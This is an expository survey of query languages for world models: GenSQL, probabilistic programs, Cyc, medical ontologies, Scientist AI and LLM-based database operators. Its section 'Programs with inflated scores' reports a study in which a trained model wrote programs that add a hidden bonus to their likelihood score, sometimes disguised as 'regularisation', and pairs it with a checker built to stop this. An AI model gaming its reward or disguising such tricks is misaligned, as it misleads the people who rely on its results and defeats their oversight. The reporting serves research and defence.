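| `GENERATE UNDER` | Creates invented rows that resemble the data |
| `GENERATIVE JOIN` | Attaches an invented row to each real one |

Suppose a tool has learned `infection_model` from national records with one row per hospital and month, and the officer has a local table of hospitals. The officer could ask:

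```sql
SELECT hospitals.name,
       PROBABILITY OF infection_model.infections > 5
       UNDER infection_model
       GIVEN infection_model.supplier = hospitals.supplier
       AS p
FROM hospitals;
```

For each local hospital, the query looks up the supplier, restricts the model to hospitals with that supplier, and returns the probability of more than five infections in a month. The result doesn't show that the supplier causes infections, because large hospitals may have more infections and also prefer certain suppliers. The officer could add the number of beds to the `GIVEN` clause, but only if the model has a column for it.

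If a hospital's supplier is missing, GenSQL ignores the condition on supplier and gives the hospital the average probability across all suppliers. Huot and colleagues chose this rule as the least surprising one, but an officer who reads only the result can't tell which probabilities were calculated using the supplier.

The paper proves two guarantees. If the model can compute its own probabilities exactly, the results of a query are exact, apart from any part that relies on random samples. If the model can only estimate them, but its estimates approach the correct values with more computation, the results of the query do too. In both cases, "correct" means correct according to the model, so if the national records are unrepresentative, GenSQL's probabilities will be wrong even when it computes them exactly.

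It is also fast. In the tests, every query on tables of up to 10,000 rows finished within milliseconds, 1.7 to 6.8 times as fast as the most similar system. These times don't include learning the model.

### Probabilities on a shared graph

A more ambitious proposal from September 2026 would extend this idea to the whole web. Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, wants organisations to publish facts with probabilities attached, using shared names for things. Such a world model would have four parts: an ontology, a starting distribution over possible graphs of facts, a rule for how actions change the graph, and a rule for how observations bear on the facts. In the proposed query language, the officer might write:

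```sparql
SELECT ?h (PROB  { ?h :hasOutbreak true }
           GIVEN { :supplierA :shippedTo ?h } AS ?p)
WHERE { ?h a :Hospital }
```

The ontology's axioms would limit the probabilities. If every cup is a container, an object can't be more likely to be a cup than to be a container. When a camera reports 0.9 for "cup" and 0.6 for "container", the system would move the numbers to the nearest pair that satisfies the axiom. If "nearest" means the smallest total squared change, both become 0.75. This adjustment makes the probabilities coherent, but it doesn't identify which original number was wrong.

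Soru's main example is a home-security system that detects someone with a box at the gate at 22:04. The system combines the local burglary rate from the police, the carrier's usual delivery hours and the household's own orders. If the household cancels an order, only one probability has to change, and anyone can trace how that change affects the answer. This is useful and hard to get from a language model alone.

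However, the paper reports no experiment and no working system. Soru lists identity, computation and calibration as open problems: the system would have to handle uncertainty about whether two names refer to the same thing, computing exact answers is #P-hard in general, and confidence scores from language models vary with the wording.

Soru also conjectures that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence unless their knowledge takes this form, partly because their probabilities are incoherent. The best models in Potash's October test were close to coherent on small problems, which weakens that argument. To refute the conjecture by Soru's standard, a language model would need to keep its probabilities coherent across paraphrases and translations, and also count cases it has to infer. Potash did not test translations or inferred cases.

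### When the program leaves something out

Suppose the officer learns that hospital 1's water was contaminated, and that contaminated water causes an outbreak with probability 0.9 whether or not recalled goods arrived. The outbreak is then no longer evidence about the supplier, so the probability of a recall should go back to 0.4. The five-line program has no variable for water, so it still returns 0.7. The query, `return recalled`, translates the question correctly in both cases, so checking only the query would not reveal the error.

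Adding the variable may not be enough. A language model could define `water_contaminated` as `flip(0.05)` and enter the officer's report as a condition, but leave the line that determines whether there is an outbreak unchanged. The new condition would then have no effect, and the answer would stay at 0.7. The Model Synthesis Architecture's final check before inference was only whether the program ran, and this program would pass. A database query that referred to a missing column would cause an error, but here the language model defines the names it invents, so no error appears.

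Wong and colleagues found similar omissions in their programs, which often failed to apply an injury to later matches until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for "before" and "after". Information can also disappear in the first step. For example, one report was that Kay had slept too little and could barely stay awake during the race. One translation included both facts, but another included only the lack of sleep.

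Comparing several programs can't reveal an omission they all share, just as voting among SQL drafts can't. The system wrote ten programs for each story, and they seem to have been much alike. Their average answers hardly changed between the first experiment, which explained how the variables were connected, and the second, which did not. Wong and colleagues report R² values between 0.76 and 1.0 for this comparison, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. People's answers changed more, especially for canoe racing, probably because they filled the gaps in different ways.

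The list of variables from the second step may be more useful. An officer who can't read WebPPL could still look through a list of possible causes of the outbreak and notice that water is missing. The researchers did not test whether people would catch such gaps.

### Wrong answers from a correct program

Even with the right program, the engine may be too slow, because each new report makes rejection sampling slower. If twenty independent reports each had an even chance of being true, only about one run in a million would agree with all of them, and 1,000 usable samples would take about a billion runs. In their third experiment, Wong and colleagues collected 500 samples per question instead of 1,000 because the unusual details made sampling much slower.

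Faster methods can give wrong answers with no sign of error. Many of them start from one world that fits the evidence and repeatedly make small changes to it. Suppose either contaminated gloves or contaminated water could explain an outbreak, and both are rare. To get from one explanation to the other, the engine has to pass through worlds with both causes or neither, which are very improbable. It may therefore stay with its starting explanation and report a probability close to 1 for it.

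Diagnostics can catch some of these failures. One is the effective sample size, which accounts for the similarity between successive samples. Ten thousand samples may contain only as much information as fifty independent ones. *RefineStat* (2025) describes a system that runs such checks on programs written by small language models and also tests how well each program predicts unseen data. If a program fails, the language model rewrites the program's starting probabilities or the part that connects them to the data. The system needs data to test against, which may not exist for a single outbreak.

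### Programs with inflated scores

A developer might try to train a model to write better programs by rewarding those that give the observed data a high probability. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that explain three yes-or-no results. Three such results have eight possible combinations, and a valid program's probabilities for them must sum to 1.

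By the fifth training step, both training runs had produced programs that broke this rule. The high-scoring ones contained a line that added a bonus to the score, sometimes under a harmless name such as "regularisation". The score was the logarithm of a probability, so it should never exceed zero. For 17 programs, it reached the researchers' cap of 20, which would correspond to a probability of about 485 million.

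Programs like these were still rare, as only about 4% of the valid programs contained the type of statement used to add a bonus. But training favours whatever scores highest, so a few could be enough to steer it in the wrong direction. Karwowski and colleagues mention Scientist AI as one of the systems for which the choice of language matters, because it needs a language in which to write its theories.

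As a remedy, they prove that a program's probabilities always sum to 1 if it uses each piece of data exactly once, adds nothing else to the score and uses only proper probability distributions. Their checker, SafeStan, enforces similar rules for Stan, a popular language for statistics. Of 1,163 existing Stan models, 62% met the rules with at most minor changes. But a program that leaves out the water supply can also meet the rules, because they only require it to be a valid probability model.

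### A fixed model or one written for the occasion

| | Fixed model, as in GenSQL | New program for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | Only those about its columns | Almost any |
| Source of the probabilities | Usually data | Mostly the language model's guesses |
| Testing in advance | Possible with data it has not seen | Hardly possible |
| If the question mentions a missing variable | An error message | An invented variable, which may have no effect |
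| Consistent answers | Across all questions | Only within one program |

The last row matters because consistency was one of the main reasons to use formal queries. Suppose the officer asks on Monday for the probability that supplier a is under recall, and the language model translates "usually" as 0.9. On Tuesday the officer asks for the probability that supplier a is *not* under recall, and a new program uses 0.6 instead. The answers are 0.7 and 0.375, which sum to 1.075, although each program is coherent. The system can avoid this by reusing Monday's program, but that program then gradually becomes a fixed model that nobody has tested on data.

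For questions about infections, suppliers and hospital size, the officer should probably use a model learned from national records. A new program is more useful for the contaminated water, which those records may not cover. The officer can also combine the two, using the learned model for the probabilities it has data for and the language model to add only the missing variable. The officer would then have far fewer guesses to check.

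## What Cyc and other large ontologies showed

For decades, people had to write down the background knowledge that a language model can now supply for each new question. Cyc is the best-known attempt to do this for common sense. Its founder, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, wanted it to contain what writers assume every reader knows, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. He expected that with enough of this knowledge the program would learn the rest by reading, and eventually by running its own experiments, but it never reached that stage. The reasons are hard to establish because Cyc's owner published very few tests.

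### Millions of rules, written by hand

*Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer* (Lenat, 2018) dates Cyc to 1984, when it began at MCC, an American research consortium. At the end of 1994, Lenat founded a company, Cycorp, to continue the project. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that 100 person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts the totals at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. *Cyc* (Liu, 2025), an obituary for the project, gives totals of 30 million rules and $200 million spent.

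Cycorp's staff decided what to enter by reading ordinary texts and looking for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. One example was "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers take "its" to mean the horse's, but if "head" is changed to "roof", they take it to mean the barn's. The staff therefore recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then made each statement as general as they could while keeping it usually true. For example, "horses have heads" became "animals have heads".

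One good generalisation could replace millions of specific rules. Separate rules to distinguish a moose from a mouse, and each of 10,000 common kinds of living thing from every other, would number about 100 million. Cyc instead uses the biological taxonomy and one rule, which is to assume that two groups have no members in common if neither contains the other.

### CycL and its contexts

Cycorp's staff write these rules in CycL, a formal language that includes all of first-order logic. Here is a rule from Lenat and Marcus's paper, in simplified CycL:

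```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X Person)
       (parent ?X ?Y))
  (loves ?X ?Y))
```

The connecting word comes first, a question mark introduces a variable, and `isa` means "is a member of". A variable without a quantifier covers every possible value, so the rule means that if X is a person and the parent of Y, then X loves Y.

Lenat and Marcus use this rule to work out whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. They need five more rules, such as "a first step is a significant accomplishment" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". The engine assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with the rules, two at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. If the rules are true, the person must therefore be smiling. But parents don't always love their children, and happy people don't always smile, so the result is an argument and not a proof.

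CycL also allows statements about other statements, which first-order logic does not. It can express "Ann believes that Medix is under recall", or much longer chains of nested beliefs, wants and worries involving several people.

Millions of statements about different times, places and stories will contradict each other. Cyc therefore divides them into microtheories, contexts within which the assertions must be consistent. Jedi can exist in the Star Wars microtheory but not in the real-world one. A microtheory also holds shared assumptions, so that facts about 2023 don't each have to repeat the year. In 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

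For the infection-control officer, this would make explicit a choice that is implicit in the English question. A supplier can be under recall in Canada but not in the United States, so "Is supplier a under recall?" has no answer until the query names a context. Someone still has to choose the right context, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to decide where a single new fact belonged. The engine also needs rules to determine where a conclusion holds when it combines a fact from one context with a rule from another.

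### Over a thousand special reasoners

The Cyc team spent years looking for a fast general method of reasoning in CycL, and Lenat and Marcus now think one probably doesn't exist. This is the conflict between expressiveness and speed that Levesque and Brachman described. To solve this, Cycorp kept CycL for writing knowledge down but also stored the same knowledge in other forms, each with a program that reasons quickly about one kind of problem.

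A theorem prover could need dozens of steps to answer "Is Austin in the Milky Way?", going from city to state to country and so on. One of Cyc's reasoners works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Another solves systems of linear equations, and another balances chemical equations. When a query arrives, the most efficient reasoner that can make progress works on it, and the process repeats until the problem is solved or time runs out. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023.

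The general theorem prover remained as a last resort. Then the team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, so around 2013 they switched it off. According to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

A user of CycL can therefore write many queries that Cyc cannot answer. Cyc can answer a grammatical query only if it has a suitable reasoner, and the user cannot tell from the query whether it does.

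### The chemistry exam

Cyc's most informative public test was the pilot of Project Halo, whose results were published in 2004. According to UT Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, the task was to build a knowledge base in four months that could do well on an Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American students take for college credit. Paul Allen's company Vulcan funded the pilot and chose 70 pages of a textbook for it. The teams came from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise and the research institute SRI, which worked with Boeing and the University of Texas.

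The exam had 100 new questions. Each team had two weeks to translate them by hand into its own formal language, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor left out anything important. The scores therefore show how well the systems reasoned once they had the right query, but not whether they could have understood the exam paper.

Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations separately.

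| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the knowledge base | Engineers and four chemists | Engineers | Engineers |
| Multiple-choice answers correct | About 70% | About 70% | Just over 50% |
| Running time in the exam | 5 hours | 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Running time after later improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | About 27 hours |

Most of the professors gave each system more than 40% for correct answers over the whole exam. That is comparable to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, where the average student scored 2.82. SRI's system scored highest and Cycorp's lowest, but the differences were small.

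When Cycorp's system couldn't find the right option in a multiple-choice question, it tried to rule out the wrong ones. This lost it some marks, because it sometimes returned several letters and got no credit for those answers. It did slightly better than the other systems on the longer calculations. Its explanations were usually correct but made the chemistry hard to find among trivial steps, and some ran to more than 16 pages.

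The most important result for Cyc is that Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as the other two but gave it no measurable advantage. A chemistry exam is a poor test of the benefits of common sense, but SRI was clearly ahead on one part that required a little of it.

All three systems failed on questions about the limits of their own methods. One question required finding the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and judging whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water, so it gives about 7.4, which would make the acid solution slightly alkaline. A system that only applies this formula cannot detect the error. Other failures came from incorrect knowledge, missing assumptions, or rules at the wrong level of generality. In its analysis, Vulcan recommended involving chemists directly, as SRI had done.

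Each team's work cost about $10,000 per page, or $10 million for a 1,000-page textbook. The obvious way to save money was to do without the engineers. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes the next system, AURA, in which scientists entered the knowledge themselves and other people asked the questions.

Little independent evidence about Cyc has appeared since. In a 2015 article, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Several organisations had tested it but kept the results private. Marcus later defended Cyc with Lenat. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", but he never managed to use it.

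### Why it fell short

Lenat and Marcus thought that language models produce plausible text without reliable reasoning, and that a system like Cyc could supply that reasoning because it can list every step of an argument and the source of every fact. Their best example comes from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis had linked many genetic mutations to diseases, but most of the links were noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. For a link between a mutation and early osteoporosis, it found a chain of about ten steps, which also implied that the patient should have slightly raised vitamin D. The researchers could then check predictions like this against patient records.

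Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is more favorable to Lenat's aims and also expresses distrust of language models, but it describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, with a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp.

One possible explanation is that Cyc still had too little knowledge. Lenat and Marcus admit that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough. Lenat compared the project to priming a pump, since each fact would make the next one easier to add. The cost per assertion did fall, from about $5 up to 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. But one would expect better tools and practice to produce a sevenfold saving over decades, and many of the later assertions were probably easier ones for particular customers, so the saving doesn't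 seem to show that Cyc had begun to learn on its own.

Cyc also could not reliably translate English into CycL, so it could not read the books it was supposed to learn from. In 2006, a system that Cycorp built for this purpose got about half of its sentences right. Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models would help, and asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether "you" had touched something blue in Paris on a particular day. GPT-3's translation left out "you" and made the date the thing that touched the object. Claude Opus 4.8's results suggest that current models are far better.

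But this progress also weakens the case for Cyc. To translate the sentence about the wet horse, a model has to connect "its" with the horse, which requires the knowledge that horses have heads and barns don't. A translator good enough to turn ordinary text into Cyc's formal language would already have much of the common sense that Cyc was meant to provide. Cyc could still add a record of which assumptions an answer depends on.

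Hand-made categories caused trouble too. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone had melted it, because its staff had entered the rule that bronze stays bronze when it melts but had not thought to add that a statue needs its shape. Lenat argued that imperfect categories mostly just waste space. A Japanese project had put large trees among the things with souls and small trees among those without, so it had to state every fact about trees twice, but the facts were still correct. This defence is fair for stored facts but less convincing for queries, because someone who asks about trees and gets only the small ones would see nothing wrong.

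The lack of probabilities is a more serious weakness for a world model. In the example of the smiling parent, all six rules except "a daughter is a child" have exceptions. If each of those five holds in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all five hold in only 77%. Lenat and Marcus call the conclusion "extremely likely", but Cyc has no general way to calculate how likely it is. They also report arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were 99% reliable, the whole chain would hold 37% of the time.

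Cyc instead collected arguments for and against an answer and preferred the more specific ones. Suppose, for illustration, that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria and that most people there speak Basque at home. Cyc would prefer that argument to the more general one that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home. This is a sensible way to choose an answer, but the user doesn't learn whether its probability is 55% or 95%.

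Secrecy explains why so few people used Cyc, but not why it never learned by itself. Secrecy also makes the other explanations hard to compare, because nobody outside Cycorp could remove half of its knowledge or replace the translator and see what changed.

Cyc did have paying customers and some lasting influence. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among its users, and quotes Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the team, who credits Cyc with techniques for reasoning at scale and representing context. These customers mostly wanted answers from their own data. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a doctor typing "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a type of heart operation). Cyc offered several query fragments, the doctor clicked on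 the ones that matched the request, and Cyc assembled them into a query.

### Two ontologies that people use

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary of more than 350,000 medical concepts, which hospitals in dozens of countries use to code patient records. Many of its concepts have formal definitions. In simplified form, one of them is:

ViralPneumonia(x) ↔ Pneumonia(x) ∧ ∃y (CausedBy(x,y) ∧ Virus(y))

A program can infer from this that viral pneumonia is both a lung disease and a viral disease. If the officer searches for patients with any viral lung disease, the results will include those with this code, even though nobody listed it.

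SNOMED CT's definitions use "and" and "there is" but leave out "not" and "or", so a program can sort the whole vocabulary quickly. As a result, SNOMED CT can't define essential hypertension, the same gap that Doyle and Patil found in NIKL. The gap matters less here because a doctor makes the diagnosis and picks the code, and the software only has to place that code in the vocabulary.

Wikidata took nearly the opposite approach. It has more than 100 million entries on almost any subject, which anyone can edit, but very few general rules. If two sources give different birth dates for a person, editors can record both with their references, which is close to the "source S said X" records in the plan for Scientist AI. Edits that violate a constraint, such as that a person should have one place of birth, usually produce a warning rather than being blocked.

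| | Cyc | SNOMED CT | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Common sense in general | Clinical records | Almost anything, mostly single facts |
| Who can change it | Cycorp's staff | An organisation with member countries | Anyone |
| General rules | Millions, in a very expressive language | Definitions in a restricted language | Few |
| Conflicting statements | Separate microtheories | Editors settle them before release | Side by side, with sources |
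| Main risk for a query | No reasoner can answer it | The concept has no adequate definition | Gaps and inconsistent categories |

SNOMED CT's users have a reason to agree on definitions because its scope is narrow. Two hospitals that exchange records need the same code for the same disease, and doctors can tell when a definition is wrong. No comparable group needed an official definition of "happy". Open editing gave Wikidata more contributors than Cycorp could have hired, and it lets outsiders find mistakes and measure gaps. But different editors classify similar things differently, so a query for all members of a category can miss some and include items that don't belong.

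Shallow axioms keep both systems fast, but the systems do little of the reasoning themselves. Neither could infer that the parent is smiling. They are useful because they don't attempt Lenat's goal, so they aren't evidence that Cyc could have reached it with a better design.

### Choosing a vocabulary for general questions

Anyone who designs a query language for a world model faces some of the same choices Lenat did, but no longer has to pay people to record obvious facts, such as that animals have heads. Formal definitions are still worth the expense for words that many people must use in the same way. The officer's hospital could well afford a two-page definition of "outbreak", even at Project Halo's prices, and it would keep the word's meaning the same across wards and years. A formal version of a microbiology textbook would be much harder to justify.

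Cyc's contexts are worth copying, at least in a simple form. Every query about recalls could include the country, the date and the source of the recall list, and the system could ask for any that the officer left out. A few such fields would be easier to manage than thousands of microtheories. General rules should also come with probabilities and some indication of which exceptions tend to occur together, since multiplying the probabilities as if the exceptions were independent can be as misleading as leaving the probabilities out.

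The system should show users the restricted part of the language in which the engine can guarantee an answer. If a question goes beyond that part, the system could offer an estimate or a simpler question, labeled as such. Cyc accepted everything that CycL could express, and a query that ran out of time looked much like one that failed because the knowledge was missing.

A fair test of Cyc would start from questions in the users' own words. In Project Halo, people translated the questions into a formal language by hand, which skipped the step at which Cyc was weakest. A fair test would also run the same questions with and without the ontology. Cycorp seems never to have published such a comparison, so after 2,000 person-years of work, outsiders still can't tell how much Cyc's common-sense knowledge contributed to the answers it gave customers.

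## Formal structure built from natural-language statements

Cyc's staff had to define a concept before anyone could use it in a query. A mixed design avoids most of that work. Formal rules govern how the parts of a query combine, but each part is a sentence in ordinary language, and a model judges whether it is true. The officer could then ask about torn boxes even though no table has a column for them:

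"Supplier a is under recall" ∧ "Supplier a's last delivery to hospital 2 arrived in torn boxes"

The planned query language of Scientist AI works like this, and some commercial databases already offer a narrower version.

### Statements joined by "not" and "and"

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use valid statements, which are either true or false, as the smallest units of a query. An invalid string such as "Hello!" can become valid with added context, as in "Yoshua uttered Hello!"

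Queries combine these statements with ¬ and ∧. That is enough to express "or" too, because "A or B" means the same as ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B). The Predictor, the part of the system that answers queries, receives a context x and a question y. It returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true if x is. For example:

- x = "Supplier a is under recall" ∧ "Supplier a shipped to hospital 2"
- y = "Hospital 2 has an outbreak"

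The language has no symbols for "every" and "some", so these words stay inside the statements. "A recalled supplier shipped to a hospital with an outbreak" is a single unit with no variables such as x or y, and the rules can't connect it to "Supplier a is under recall". A program could write out every combination of supplier and hospital and join them with "or", but only if the officer has a complete list of both. For 100 suppliers and 100 hospitals, that makes 10,000 combinations.

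Even when both versions exist, the language doesn't force the Predictor to give them the same probability. The Predictor has to learn from data that they mean the same thing. The one-sentence version also lacks the repeated letter that distinguished the officer's formula from the near miss, so a solver can't detect that mistake there.

The Predictor's probabilities aren't guaranteed to follow the rules either. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the coherent set of probabilities that results from updating a starting distribution on the data. But Bengio and colleagues expect that the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent distribution, so its probabilities for a statement and its negation might not sum to 1.

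### Predictions that change the outcome

Some questions are about what would happen if someone acted. The notation do(·) marks a value that someone sets from outside rather than observes. If the officer learns that the system has published a high probability of a glove shortage, that is evidence of a shortage, because the number was presumably based on relevant information. If someone sets the published number by hand, it is no longer evidence of a shortage, but hospitals may still react by stocking up.

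Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer such queries about its own published predictions. However, the language they define does not include do(·). They sketch how a larger definition could include it but leave the details for later.

They also want a published prediction to remain right after people have reacted to it. Suppose a shortage has a probability of 0.2 without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of q adds 0.5q to it. The system should then publish 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Other cases may have several such numbers, or none.

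### How a statement gets its meaning

Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn what "outbreak" means without a dictionary definition, from everything the statement helps to explain, including measurements, paraphrases, translations, contradictions and people's reports. They call this semantic anchoring.

They argue that this produces the right meaning because training favours shorter explanations. A single fact, such as "compound C has property P", can explain why papers, textbooks and forum posts in several languages agree. If the Predictor attached a different meaning to the sentence, it would need extra assumptions to explain the same texts.

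This is persuasive for a word like "rain", which appears in countless records and can be measured with instruments. It is weaker when two meanings fit almost all the data equally well. For example, a "recalled supplier" could be one that is under recall now or one that was under recall when it last shipped. Most recalled suppliers in the news are both, so the Predictor has little basis for telling the two meanings apart. The data would do even less to fix the meaning of a label that only one hospital uses, such as "amber supplier".

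For weakly anchored statements, Bengio and colleagues recommend calibrated uncertainty or abstention. The system can use two thresholds to turn a probability into "true", "false" or "unknown", and the software around the Predictor can withhold the answer. They also define a failure of caution, which at a tolerance of 0.1 means that the Predictor reports more than 0.95 when the ideal posterior is below 0.9, or less than 0.05 when the ideal posterior is above 0.1. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, assuming that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the queries people submit.

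That proof compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with what the officer meant. If the Predictor has learned the wrong meaning of "amber supplier" with high confidence, it will have no basis for abstaining. Only the separate assumption of semantic coverage rules this out, by requiring that the Predictor allow for the intended reading.

### Database conditions that a model judges

Databases use the same idea for a more modest purpose. A semantic operator is a database operation with an instruction in ordinary language. In the syntax of Google's BigQuery, a query might be:

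```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM reviews
WHERE supplier = 'a'
  AND AI.IF(text, 'the review complains about delivery');
```

The database finds supplier a's reviews in the usual way. It then sends the text of each review and the instruction to a language model, keeps the rows for which the model answers "yes", and counts them. Other operators match rows from two tables, rank rows or sort them into categories. In the early 2010s, before language models could make these judgements, systems such as CrowdDB sent them to paid workers.

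*SUQL* (2023), an early version with language models, added two functions to SQL, one that summarises a text and one that answers a question about it. Its restaurant-search assistant found a place that met all of a user's requirements 90.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a system that turned the data into plain text. *Semantic Operators* (2024) introduced LOTUS, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of specialised programs and ran up to 3.6 times as fast as the most accurate alternatives.

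Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Text2SQL is Not Enough*, tested methods on 80 questions that ordinary SQL can't answer from the tables alone. Their own method uses a model to write a query, runs the query, and then uses a model to write an answer from the result. Standard methods answered at most 20% of the questions correctly. According to Dave and colleagues, programs built on LOTUS scored about 20 to 65 percentage points higher. But people wrote those programs by hand, so the scores don't show that an automatic translator would choose the right operators.

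*SemBench* (Lao, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems on 55 queries about text, images and sound. All four used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives average quality, where 1 is perfect, and average cost per query.

| System | Filter: quality | Filter: cost | Join: quality | Join: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 0.90 | $0.34 | 0.61 | $2.74 |
| Palimpzest | 0.78 | $0.40 | 0.70 | $3.29 |
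| ThalamusDB | 0.70 | $0.19 | 0.49 | $0.14 |
| BigQuery | 0.57 | $0.36 | 0.60 | $1.02 |

These are high prices for tables that mostly had a few hundred or a few thousand rows. Joins cost the most because a simple join has the model judge every possible pair of rows. One join of text with images took 40,000 model calls and cost about $14 with LOTUS and $16 with Palimpzest, for a quality of about 0.3. Doubling the size of the tables raised the number of calls to 160,000. ThalamusDB saves money by putting many rows into one prompt, but this made its joins less accurate.

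Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and the researchers switched off its reasoning, so current systems should do better. Stronger models may also handle larger prompts better. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026), GPT-5 filtered rows more accurately and used fewer tokens when it received all the rows at once rather than one at a time.

### Accurate compared with what?

Many systems reduce costs with a cascade. A cheap model scores every record, the system accepts those with high scores and rejects those with low ones, and a more expensive model judges the rest. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four cascades on ten tasks with about 254,000 records. The target was 95% agreement with the expensive model. LOTUS reached it in 98.2% of runs, but its failures were concentrated on long legal contracts. Designing shortcuts for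 Task Cascade was so expensive that the system cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as sending every record to the expensive model.

The target depends heavily on which expensive model sets the standard. When asked to find contracts that contain a promise not to sue or not to challenge intellectual property rights, Gemma 4 12B selected 47% of the contracts and Qwen 3.6 27B selected 19%, so they must disagree on at least 28%. A cascade that agrees with Gemma on 95% of the contracts can therefore agree with Qwen on at most 77%. For "expresses an overall positive opinion of the game", the two models selected almost the same share of reviews, 43%. A formal query would have forced someone to resolve the vagueness in the criterion, but here each model resolves it differently.

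High agreement can also hide large differences when few rows pass the filter. In *SemReuse*, Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues (2026) ran the same filters with several open models. Any two models agreed on 92–97% of the rows but shared only 49–70% of their selected rows.

### What the engine can and can't check

The formal part of these queries keeps its advantages. Anyone who can read SQL can see whether the query restricts the reviews to supplier a, and the database counts the selected rows correctly. But the engine can't rely on logical relations between the natural-language sentences it passes to the model.

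Tran-Truong and colleagues wanted to use such relations to reduce model calls. If a document about baseball is always about sports, a system that has rejected a document for "sports" can skip it for "baseball". They wrote 24 implications between filters before running any of the filters. With Llama 3.1 8B, only one implication held for every document, and its two filters had identical wording. For the median implication, 9.3% of the documents that passed the narrower filter failed the broader one. Two larger models accepted documents for "medicine" but rejected 62–66% of them for "science".

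Reusing old results without checks reduced the share of correct documents found to 69%. With checks and repairs, reuse reduced the number of calls by only about 6%. These models had 8 to 27 billion parameters, and a frontier model would probably be more consistent. Still, if changing "medicine" to "science" has such effects, a paraphrase is also likely to select different rows. In Potash's test, even current models gave different probabilities when only the wording of the question changed.

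Ordinary databases can also rearrange queries, because filtering before or after a join gives the same result. *When Plans Change Answers* (Kim, 2026) shows that the order can change the result when a system sets its acceptance threshold using the rows it receives. In one constructed case, filtering reviews before joining them to orders gives a result in which about 82% of the rows are correct, compared with 99.8% when filtering after the join.

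### How errors accumulate

Suppose the officer searches 10,000 delivery notes for "the packaging arrived damaged", and 100 of them report damage. A model that classifies each note correctly 99% of the time will find 99 of those 100, but it will also wrongly include 99 of the other 9,900, so half of the officer's list will be wrong.

A "there is" question is even more sensitive to errors. If no packaging was damaged, the correct answer to "Is there a note that reports damage?" is "no", but wrongly accepting a single note changes it to "yes". With independent errors at a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of a false "yes" across 10,000 notes is still 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

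When a query joins conditions with "and", each filter loses some correct rows. If two filters each keep 95% of the correct rows and their errors are independent, together they keep about 90%. To keep 95% overall, two equally accurate filters would each have to keep about 97.5%. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (2026) instead sets a target for the whole chain and lets some filters make more mistakes than others.

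Joins can magnify a single mistake. In Kim's example, a retailer wants to contact everyone who ordered a product with a review that reports a battery fire. A cheap model estimates the probability that each review reports one, and the system accepts reviews with a probability of at least 0.5. The last column shows the expected number of orders wrongly included or missed.

| Review | Probability of a fire report | Orders | Decision | Expected wrong or missing orders |
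|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2 | Accept | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 40 | Accept | 4 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 5 | Accept | 2 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 100 | Reject | 30 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 3 | Reject | 0.15 |

The filter finds about 88% of the expected fire reports counted by review, but only 58% counted by order, because the fourth product has so many buyers. Sending only that product's review to a better model raises the second figure to 99.8%, assuming, as Kim does, that the better model makes no mistakes. This would add little expense, but Kim has tested the approach only in simulations. The approach also needs calibrated probabilities, and Hou and colleagues found that the cheap models in cascades were often overconfident.

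The system could also keep the probabilities instead of turning them into "yes" or "no". If Ann ordered the second and fourth products, the chance that she should get a warning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93. The reviews then become uncertain facts in a probabilistic database, and some queries over them are #P-hard again.

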